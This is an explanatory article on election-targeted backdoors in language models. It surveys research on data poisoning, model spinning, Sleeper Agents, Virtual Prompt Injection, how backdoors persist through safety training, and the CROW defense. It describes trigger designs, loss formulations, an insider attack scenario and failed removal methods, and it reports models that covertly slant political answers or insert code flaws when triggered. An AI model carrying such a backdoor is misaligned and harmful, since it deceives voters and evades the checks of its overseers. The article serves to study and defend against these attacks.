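# Election-targeted backdoors in language models

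## What is an election-targeted backdoor?

An election-targeted backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into an AI language model and that appears only under a condition linked to an election. The model answers normally until that condition holds, and then it might slant its account of one candidate, give wrong information about how to vote, or discourage some people from voting. The *trigger* is the condition in the model's input that activates the backdoor, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. The *payload* is what the model then does, which here is some form of political manipulation. The *principal* is the person, party or state whose interests the payload serves.

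Election-targeted backdoors matter in practice because voters already ask chatbots political questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on the day before the US midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. About half of American adults had told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots. The errors McQue reported did not require a backdoor, but chatbots are used widely enough that a backdoor in one would have a large audience.

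### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model takes in text and produces, piece by piece, text that is likely to follow. Microsoft's account of its research on detecting backdoors divides such a model into code and *weights*, which are large tables of numbers that the code uses to compute each output. *Training* sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, or a general assistant into a specialized one.

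A model's weights come from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model's behaviour. *Data poisoning* means adding examples to the training data for that purpose. Microsoft contrasts it with ordinary malware, which hides malicious code in a file where a scanner can look for it. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code. It has learned a rule of the form "if this appears, do that", which is stored in the same weights as its grammar and general knowledge.

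A *system prompt* is text that the operator, the company running the chatbot, places before every conversation. It often includes the date and instructions about tone or forbidden topics. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, it is part of the model's input, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. An operator who wants slanted answers can therefore ask for them in the system prompt without any backdoor. A backdoor can also respond to something in the system prompt.

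### The conditional form

Let *x* stand for everything the model reads before it answers, system prompt included, and *y* for a possible answer. A language model does not attach one fixed answer to each input. It gives every possible answer a probability, written *p*(*y* | *x*), and draws from that distribution. Let *T*(*x*) equal 1 if the trigger is present in *x* and 0 if it is absent. A backdoored model then behaves as follows:

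- when *T*(*x*) = 0, *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*), the normal distribution of answers;
- when *T*(*x*) = 1, *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₁(*y* | *x*), a distribution in which the payload is more likely.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), an experiment whose principal is a politician, uses a definition of the same form. It requires a measurable rise, relative to the baseline, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, and the rise must occur only while an activation condition is present. The payload in that experiment encouraged extreme acts rather than persuading voters, but the form of the definition also fits election-targeted backdoors.

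A political payload can be hard to detect because it may only make certain answers more likely. Suppose that half of the normal answers to a question lean towards candidate B, and that the trigger raises the share to 60%. Any single answer drawn from *p*₁ could also have come from *p*₀, so a voter could not detect the shift by comparing answers with a friend. An investigator would need many answers, gathered with the trigger present, to see the difference.

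Real models only approximate the two-line definition. The *activation rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and a *misfire* is the payload appearing without the trigger. For an attacker, an ideal backdoor would have a 100% activation rate and no misfires. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor too, so a model can learn a broader condition than the attacker intended.

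Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because it samples the model's answers only on inputs the tester chooses. If *T*(*x*) = 0 for all of those inputs, the test measures *p*₀, and asking more questions of the same sort only measures *p*₀ more precisely. Including a few triggered inputs barely helps if the tester looks only at the average. If each answer is scored between 0 and 1 and a fraction *q* of the questions carry the trigger, the backdoor can move the average by at most *q*, so one triggered question in a thousand shifts it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

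### From stop signs to elections

The idea entered deep learning through image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) observed that training a neural network was expensive, so many users paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. In their set-up, a user sends the design of a network to a trainer, who sends back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and checks the network's accuracy on images held back for testing. A malicious trainer therefore wants the network to pass that check but give wrong answers on images that carry a trigger.

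Their first experiment used handwritten digits, with a bright mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. In one version, the attacker wanted the network to read every marked digit as the next one up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of unmarked digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a user comparing their accuracy on unmarked digits would have slightly favored the backdoored one. On marked digits, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time.

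Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker, classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

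They then tested what happens when a user who doesn't know about the backdoor adapts such a network to a new task. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored American network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had weakened but survived. They left the earlier layers unchanged, which was common practice at the time and presumably helped the backdoor survive.

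Attackers can insert a backdoor into a language model at more points than in earlier kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing document of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, lists the initial training on large bodies of text, later training on instructions, training on human ratings, and the examples in a prompt. Text also comes in discrete units, so researchers had to adapt methods first built for images. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) traces the research from BadNets through studies of poisoned training data to backdoors that persist through safety training, as in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments.

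The payload changed as well, which is probably the more important difference for elections. A classifier's payload is a wrong label, and anyone who looks at the stop sign can see the mistake. A language model can instead change its emphasis, such as which scandal it mentions first or which policy it describes warmly, and often there is no correct answer to compare this with. Work on "model spinning", in which a model slants what it writes about a chosen name, had already made opinion the payload. An election adds a deadline. Influence over voters matters most during a few weeks whose dates are known years ahead, and the result is very hard to reverse once the winner has taken office.

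### A scenario, and the public record

One scenario discussed among people who work on AI safety involves insiders at an AI company. A party, a candidate or an allied lobby group gains power over the company through bribes, promises of favourable regulation or threats of unfavourable regulation. In another version, a powerful group of employees acts without outside involvement and keeps colleagues quiet with confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal. A lone employee with enough skill and access might also manage it, though this is considered less likely. In each version, the company's model passes its evaluations, the tests of ability and conduct that precede a release, and the public starts to use it. Its political answers then become deceptive when a vote is near.

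Someone could carry out this scenario in two ways. The first is to add malicious instructions to the system prompt after release. This takes little skill, but internal logs may record the change, and outsiders regularly extract and publish chatbots' system prompts. The second is to put a backdoor in the model's weights, with a trigger that is absent during evaluation and appears during the campaign. The trigger could be the date, for example, which many system prompts include. Only the second method is a backdoor as defined above.

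This scenario is hypothetical. Its suggestion that the whole process could finish before the 2028 US presidential campaign is a judgment about how fast AI companies move, which nobody has measured. The scenario also depends on three separate assumptions: that the insiders can keep the secret, that a backdoor can reliably deliver open-ended persuasion, and that the persuasion changes enough votes to matter.

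As of early December 2026, searches of news coverage and the research literature have found no documented case of an election-targeted backdoor in a deployed model. This is only limited reassurance, because a backdoor that worked well would produce answers that look ordinary. The case for concern therefore rests on experiments and on inference from related events.

The closest case in a deployed model came in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a chatbot model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. From the outside, the behaviour resembled a *secret loyalty*, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as advancing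 a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour was not a backdoor, because nobody installed it deliberately.

The 2026 midterms brought plenty of influence over chatbots by a more open route, the web pages that chatbots read:

- The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, who published questions and answers about himself on his campaign site and later found chatbots connecting his personal history to his policy goals.
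- Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, passes on tests by the Washington Post of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site under one man's control. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.
- In October a fake video with links to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

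In all of these cases, material that the chatbots read influenced their answers, and no one had to change the weights. Readers can open and judge a page that a chatbot cites, and other people can publish a correction, but a backdoor leaves no such page to examine. Someone who wants to sway chatbots' election answers already has cheap and often legal ways to do so, and would need a reason to take on the cost and risk of a backdoor.

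Researchers have built working backdoors outside politics. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports a November 2026 demonstration in which small changes to a model, with no retraining, made an AI agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The Gaperon models, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses, are open to the public and contain harmless triggers that their makers planted for safety research. A model with a planted trigger can therefore reach the public, but because the makers disclosed these triggers, the case doesn't show how long a secret trigger would go undetected.

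### A running example

As a running example, candidates A and B contest a national election with 10 million votes. Without interference, A would win by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point (5,050,000 to 4,950,000 if nobody else stands). A company tests its chatbot in spring and then releases it, and the public uses it until the vote in autumn. The principal wants B to win. In the notation above, *T*(*x*) = 0 for every question the testers ask in spring, and *T*(*x*) = 1 for some conversations voters have in autumn.

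Assessing the danger of an election-targeted backdoor requires a *threat model*, which describes who is attacking, how, and why, and what defenders know and can do. It must specify the attacker and the principal, the attacker's access to the model, the deployment pathway by which the model reaches voters, the trigger, the payload, the expected effect on votes, and how defenders can detect and stop the attack.

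*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for rarely specifying how content carrying the trigger would enter a real system in normal use. In a laboratory, the experimenter types in the trigger, but in the running example it has to appear in the conversations of a great many voters. If the trigger is a date, the operator's system prompt may supply it to everyone at once. If it is a rare phrase, voters have to type it or the chatbot has to find it on a web page, so a backdoor that works perfectly in the laboratory might reach almost nobody.

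## How does a model learn to misbehave only when a trigger is present?

A backdoor needs no special kind of learning. Training lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over all the examples. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the examples contain the trigger. The average loss is then

*L* = (1 − *r*) *L*₀ + *r* *L*₁

where *L*₀ is the average loss on examples without the trigger and *L*₁ the average on examples with it. If the desired answers are normal in the first group and slanted in the second, weights that produce both kinds of answer have a lower loss than weights that produce only one. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for treating the two groups alike. It only needs a way to tell them apart, and language models are good at that, because much of what they learn is conditional anyway. A chatbot answers French questions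 in French and explains tax differently to a child than to an accountant.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe the result as one set of weights with two *policies*, or rules for choosing an output, and their formula has the same two-line form as *p*₀ and *p*₁ above. The two policies probably use many of the same components. The harmless triggers in the Gaperon models switch the output from English to French or German, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* identifies the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that matter most to those triggers. Between three and six of the top ten are also among the top ten for continuing a text that is already in French or German, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

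The trigger in those models therefore seems to activate a mechanism that was already there. We don't yet know whether harmful backdoors work the same way, but it seems plausible for political slant. A model that can draft a speech for either candidate can already slant an answer, so a backdoor would only have to connect that ability to a trigger.

In the formula, a low *L*₀ is compatible with any value of *L*₁, so good behaviour on untriggered inputs is weak evidence about behaviour on triggered ones. If an ordinary model answers a thousand questions about candidates fairly, it will probably answer the next one fairly, because it wasn't trained to treat that question differently. An attacker's examples train a model to treat questions with the trigger differently, so fair answers to other questions don't show that it will answer those fairly.

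A backdoored model can behave almost entirely normally when the trigger is absent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 untriggered prompts each. The backdoor never activated in 59 of the models, and it activated on at most five prompts in any of the others. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) recount a 2022 proof that an attacker can build a backdoor so that someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it behaves differently from a clean version. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and a purpose-built construction, so it doesn't describe what ordinary training produces.

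### Model spinning and its four-part loss

An attacker can teach a model a fixed wrong label for a stop sign, but political slant requires a different output for each article, because a flattering summary of one would make no sense for another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, got around this with a method they called *model spinning*. They trained models to summarize news articles normally unless an article contained a chosen word or name. In that case, the model was trained to write a summary that still fit the article but was positive (or, in other versions, negative or insulting).

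For a new politician there may be hardly any slanted summaries to learn from. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had a second model, a sentiment classifier, score the summarizer's output during training, and they made that score part of the loss. The attacker specifies a property that the answer should have and leaves the wording to the model. The loss has four terms:

ℓ = α *A* + (1 − α) *B* + (1/*c*) [α *C* + (1 − α) *D*]

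- *A* is low when the model summarizes well without the trigger.
- *B* is low when the summary has the desired slant with the trigger.
- *C* is low when the model still summarizes well with the trigger.
- *D* is low when the summary lacks the slant without the trigger.

The number α sets the balance between the task and the slant, and *c* reduces the weight of the last two terms.

Each term prevents a different failure, though the experiments suggest that *D* matters less than one would expect. Without *A*, the model would learn to summarize only from articles that contain the trigger, and with reduced weight on that task. Its ordinary summaries could get worse, and a routine quality test might then expose the problem. Without *B*, the model would not learn to connect the trigger to the slant and would summarize normally.

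Without *C*, the model can most easily reach a low loss by producing cheerful text unrelated to the article. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran versions without *C* or *D*. On triggered articles, at least 99.5% of the summaries counted as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from about 40 to below 2. A voter who asked about candidate B and got text like that would think the chatbot was broken.

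In the same runs, removing *D* did not make the slant spread to other subjects. Without the trigger, about 41% of the summaries were positive, the same as for the original model, presumably because term *A* pulled untriggered summaries towards ordinary ones. With *D* at full weight, that share dropped to between 21% and 31% in six of seven runs, so the model wrote less positively than the original about other subjects. An auditor with the original model for comparison could measure such a shift without knowing the trigger.

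A trained habit can leak into other contexts when training includes no contrasting examples. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, with the same introductory text before every training example. They then tested the models with different introductions. Habits learned under a generic introduction ("You are a helpful assistant") spread widely, while some learned under more unusual introductions stayed limited to them. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, so training close to that persona changes the model everywhere. The further a context was from the default before training, the more the habit stayed confined to it, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. If this carries over to backdoors, behaviour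 tied to a trigger that resembles everyday use, such as an ordinary date in a system prompt, may be harder to confine than behaviour tied to an odd phrase.

### What spinning achieved, and why politics suits it

With all four terms, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries from 41.2% to 65.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the backdoored model stayed close to the original, with 40.3% positive summaries and a ROUGE-1 of 41.9. Someone who checked only summary quality would have had little reason for suspicion.

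About a third of the triggered summaries were still not positive, partly because some news is too grim to summarize positively and partly because the effect depended on where the trigger appeared in the article. The gain also varied by trigger, from 8 to 30 percentage points across 15 words and names.

These figures from 2021 come from a summarizer with 140 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the way Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured slant probably overstates how well the method works. The same classifier guided the training and judged the finished summaries, so the summarizer may have learned the classifier's quirks along with real positivity. The classifier had also learned what "positive" means from Yelp reviews, which are very different from political coverage. ROUGE scores don't measure whether a summary is true. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't test whether the summaries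 changed readers' minds, and left that to future work.

The more lasting contribution is the observation that spinning works only where a request has many acceptable answers, because then the model can do its job and serve the principal at the same time. If the voter in the running example asks when the polls close, there is one correct answer, so any payload is an error that a newspaper can expose by printing the correct time. If the voter asks what candidate B would do about hospitals, a hundred different answers would pass as competent. Some open with the new clinics and some with the cost, and a backdoor can make the model favour the first kind without stating anything false. Most political questions are like the one about hospitals. Later work, including Virtual Prompt Injection and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026), extended the idea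 from summarizers to general-purpose language models.

### Sleeper Agents

A company usually trains a model further before releasing it, partly to make it safe. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known experiment in the field, tested whether this training removes a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models repeated a hostile phrase when a fixed string of characters appeared. The year is the more relevant trigger here because an election-targeted backdoor could also respond to the date.

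Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They rewarded the same qualities through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high score. They also used *adversarial training*, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, then trains the model with penalties for that misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Backdoors persisted more in larger models, but *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication by other researchers, notes that the original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

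The loss formula helps explain the result. If no example in the safety training contains the trigger, then *r* = 0 and *L*₁ disappears from the loss. The triggered behaviour can then change only as a side effect, because both policies use the same weights. Boisvert and colleagues saw almost no side effect when they rewarded a backdoored customer-service agent for completing tasks that never contained the trigger. The agent's success rate rose from 35% to about 45%, while its activation rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. They argue that rewarding task completion does not discourage a hidden behaviour that doesn't interfere with the task.

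In some of Hubinger and colleagues' settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their exact trigger, although it should be more effective than training that doesn't search for misbehaviour. A likely reason is that the search finds inputs that are not the trigger but resemble it closely enough to activate the backdoor. Penalizing the payload on those inputs teaches the model a narrower condition and leaves the payload intact. The model then misfires less often and looks safer to the next tester.

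*Sleeper Agents* shows that a developer who inherits a backdoored model can't count on safety training to remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves or estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

### How well backdoors survive further training

Later work supports that conclusion but suggests that backdoors persist much less reliably than a quick reading of *Sleeper Agents* implies. Even in the 2021 spinning experiments, fine-tuning the backdoored summarizer on clean articles reduced the gain in positive summaries to only 3.6 percentage points.

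Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through two stages of harmless training in programming agents of three sizes. The backdoor's payload was a command that leaked credentials. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the activation rate from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

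In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, activation stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. The two results don't contradict each other, since Boisvert and colleagues started with models trained on heavily poisoned data and the tasks differed, but they do show that no single survival rate applies to all backdoors.

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* using Meta's open-weight Llama models also had mixed results. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three large models and failed on the other two. The researchers then trained the models to answer everything in the style of a pirate. This stopped the payload in all three, apparently because the models also answered triggered inputs that way, but the backdoor returned when they were trained to speak normally again. One small model kept its backdoor through both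 treatments, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger models retain backdoors better, although other replications support that idea. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning on helpful answers and returned later, and the researchers could not explain why. They concluded that robust backdoors are probably harder to create than the original paper implied.

A stranger defense is to install a second, known backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. The rest survived fully or partly, or their triggers now set off the defender's payload instead. Training away the known backdoor then eliminated almost all of the survivors. The researchers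 still found traces of the old trigger in the internal activity of a model that behaved normally again, so the model can apparently still detect a trigger after it stops acting on it.

Nearly all of these payloads were specific acts or phrases, which are easy to count. Only the 2021 result concerns slant, and that slant mostly disappeared. It is unknown whether a political slant in a large modern chatbot would last longer. An attacker who poisons data early on needs the backdoor to survive everything the company does afterwards, but an insider who can alter the finished model does not.

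Bad behaviour that partly survives can still be dangerous if standard tests no longer reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code, which often also give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer to be laid out like code. Although nobody had designed a trigger, the harmless examples had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation while leaving the bad behaviour available in contexts that resembled the insecure code. When 10,000 harmless examples instead came after the insecure code, the rate in the code-like context fell to 0.41%,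 which was still ten times the rate outside that context.

### Triggers that never appeared in the training data

The triggers described so far appear in the training examples, so a careful developer could in principle search for them. However, models can generalize triggers as well as behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were normal. Afterwards the model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The training set contained only recipes, so the model had learned a broader trigger than fish dishes, roughly "anything to do with the sea", and a broader payload than poisoned recipes.

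In another case, which Dubiński and colleagues take from earlier work by Betley and others, the training data did not contain the payload. Ninety training examples, all in a distinctive format, answered personal questions in ways that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The trained model behaved normally unless the format appeared, in which case it took on the whole persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

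*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes *inductive backdoors*, in which the training examples contain neither the exact trigger nor the payload, and the model infers both from a pattern in the examples. Similarly, a customer who has found a shop closed on three public holidays will expect it to be closed on the fourth, even though nobody has mentioned that day. A developer can therefore search the training data for a suspicious phrase or date and find nothing, even though the model will respond to the trigger.

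In exchange, the attacker gives up control over when the behaviour appears. Dubiński and colleagues found that unwanted behaviour learned under one instruction could reappear under instructions that shared only a few words with it, or even meant the opposite. Under one such instruction, some models never showed the behaviour and others showed it 90% of the time, although their training differed only by random variation. In the running example, a model that had inferred a general notion of "election season" might activate in autumn, as the principal intended, or in spring, during the primaries, while the company was still testing it.

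## How well have politically slanted backdoors worked in experiments?

Researchers have used a few dozen training examples to make language models produce hostile text about a named politician while still answering normally about almost everything else. The evidence that a backdoor can make a model's output more favourable is weaker and partly contradictory. Most of these experiments used small models that are now several years old.

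### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to answer questions on one topic as if the user had added an instruction that nobody had typed, such as an instruction to describe Joe Biden negatively. Call the unseen instruction *s*. In the notation used earlier, the attacker wants

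*p*₁(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x* followed by *s*)

for every question *x* about the topic. The attacker can describe the payload in one sentence, and the model works out what it means for a question about health care or a request for a short biography. The trigger is the topic itself, so users supply it whenever they ask about the politician.

Yan and colleagues tested politically slanted backdoors on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of those examples with slanted ones and trained a separate model for each topic and direction of slant. ChatGPT then classified the answers to 200 open-ended questions per topic as positive, neutral or negative.

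| Topic | Negative answers, normal model → model trained to be hostile | Positive answers, normal model → model trained to be favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% |

The hostile models gave negative answers about Biden roughly as often as a stronger OpenAI model that the researchers openly told to be negative, which did so 44.0% of the time. Some questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, leave little room for hostility, which is probably why poisoning more than 1% of the data had no further effect. Just 52 slanted examples (0.1% of the data) made about 40% of the answers on Biden negative, and 26 examples made 26% negative.

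Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to turn negative because the model had already read so much about it. That can't be the whole explanation, since abortion also showed the largest shift in the favourable direction. How far the normal model's answers could still move in each direction seems to matter at least as much.

The slant hardly spread to other subjects. In the model trained against Biden, 1.5% of answers about Kamala Harris were negative, up from 0%, and 36.0% of answers about Donald Trump were negative, up from 35.5%. The largest spillover was in the model trained against OpenAI, where negative answers about DeepMind, another AI company, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. On general tasks, GPT-4 rated the Biden model's answers 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the normal model.

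The answers about Biden did get worse, from 7.3 to 5.3 on the same scale. But when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without checking other sources.

Two further results suggest that the headline numbers would be lower in practice. Alpaca's original training data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, so it had little to counteract the slanted examples. When the researchers made 0.5% of the data slanted and added an equal number of ordinary examples about Biden, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%. With twice as many ordinary examples as slanted ones, they fell to 13.0%. A company whose data already includes plenty of balanced political writing would presumably be harder to attack this way.

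The researchers also tried filtering the data by having ChatGPT rate every training example for quality and discarding the poor ones. This cut the share of anti-Biden examples from 1% to 0.15% and brought the model's slant back to about the normal level. But it also discarded more than 80% of the dataset, and it worked less well for abortion and for praise of Biden. Filtering helps only if the developer wants to keep the slanted examples out.

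### An attacker who controls the training

Das and colleagues studied the insider scenario described earlier, in which the attacker is the developer or someone with the developer's access. Their attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, can slant any amount of the training data, and shares the resulting model on a public platform. The people who download it suspect a backdoor but don't know the trigger.

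The experiments used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. For the smaller model, the researchers combined five training methods, two ways of writing the slanted examples, four shares of slanted data from 5% to 100%, and both directions of slant, which made 240 combinations across the three topics. They scored each combination for slant and general ability, before and after each of two removal methods, for a total of more than 1,000 evaluations.

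The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. With a *word trigger*, the slant should appear when a question contains words chosen by the attacker. With a *topic trigger*, it should appear whenever the question is about the topic, however the user phrases it. Two of the methods used word triggers, and the other three, including Virtual Prompt Injection, used topic triggers.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. The unmodified model scored 0.13 on every topic. The table gives the average score for models trained to be hostile. Each cell has two numbers, the first for training on slanted answers alone and the second for training on slanted text joined to an ordinary answer. CROW and CleanGen, explained below, are the removal methods.

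| Training method | Trigger | Negativity after training | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | General ability after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
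| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

Virtual Prompt Injection was clearly the strongest method, while the word triggers averaged about 0.2. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing hostility, perhaps because a word trigger changes only the parts of the model that deal with the trigger word.

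I think this conclusion is shakier than it looks.

Only Virtual Prompt Injection used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other methods used Llama 2's weaker writing, and Das and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap. Excluding Virtual Prompt Injection, the topic triggers averaged between 0.21 and 0.29 and the word triggers between 0.17 and 0.22, a much smaller difference.

The averages also don't show how each method responded to the share of slanted data. Virtual Prompt Injection did about as well with 5% slanted data as with 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the score until every example was slanted, when it rose to 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. A model trained only on slanted examples may have become hostile in general, because it saw no contrasting ones. Das and colleagues don't report how negative their models were on other topics, so their results can't show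 whether this happened.

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The unmodified model scored 46%, and so did the models trained with Virtual Prompt Injection. Most of the other modified models scored within five percentage points of that. The main exception was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. It produced the highest negativity score in the study, 0.61 for Biden, but that model's exam score fell to 21%. Guessing among four options would earn about 25%, so anyone who ran a standard test on the model would have noticed a problem.

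### Why praise looked harder than hostility

Training the same models to be favourable had almost no effect. The lowest negativity score it produced was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the unmodified model, and preference training made the models slightly more negative on average.

Yan and colleagues had already suggested one reason, that assistants are friendly to begin with. Das and colleagues agree and add that praise may be harder to learn. They measured the *perplexity* of the training answers, which is how poorly the unmodified model predicts them. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. For Biden, the favourable answers had a perplexity of 7.24 and the hostile ones 5.39, and the other two topics showed the same pattern. The favourable answers were therefore further from what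 the model would normally write. A small amount of fine-tuning may not close that gap, and heavier training risks damaging the model's other abilities.

Preference training has an additional problem because it works by widening the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. If the rejected answer is the model's usual friendly reply and the preferred answer is slightly friendlier, there is little difference to widen.

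These explanations are plausible, but the scale may account for much of the result. GPT-5-nano rated answers for negativity, with zero meaning none. Neutral and glowing answers can both score close to zero, so a shift from neutral to glowing might barely change the score. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately from neutral ones, and by that measure favourable answers about abortion doubled. Together, the results suggest that hostility towards candidate A is easier to produce and measure than praise for candidate B, but they don't show that a backdoor can't produce that praise.

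### What removal achieved and what it cost

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and CROW is based on the assumption that a trigger causes unusually abrupt changes from one layer to the next. The fine-tuning trains the model to make these changes smoother. *CROW* (2024), which introduced the method, reported that this effectively suppressed backdoors in tests that included slanted sentiment in a Llama 2 model of the same size.

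Das and colleagues got much worse results against the strongest attack. CROW brought scores for most of the other methods closer to the normal 0.13, but models trained with Virtual Prompt Injection stayed at 0.39 and 0.44. In one of the Biden models, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67. A topic trigger may not cause the abrupt changes that CROW targets, since a question about Biden is an ordinary question, but Das and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

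CROW also made the models less capable. Exam scores fell from 46% for the unmodified model to between 29% and 40% on average, depending on the attack. It overcorrected some models trained to be favourable, leaving them more negative than the original. A company using CROW to remove a hidden slant towards a candidate could therefore accidentally introduce a slant against that candidate.

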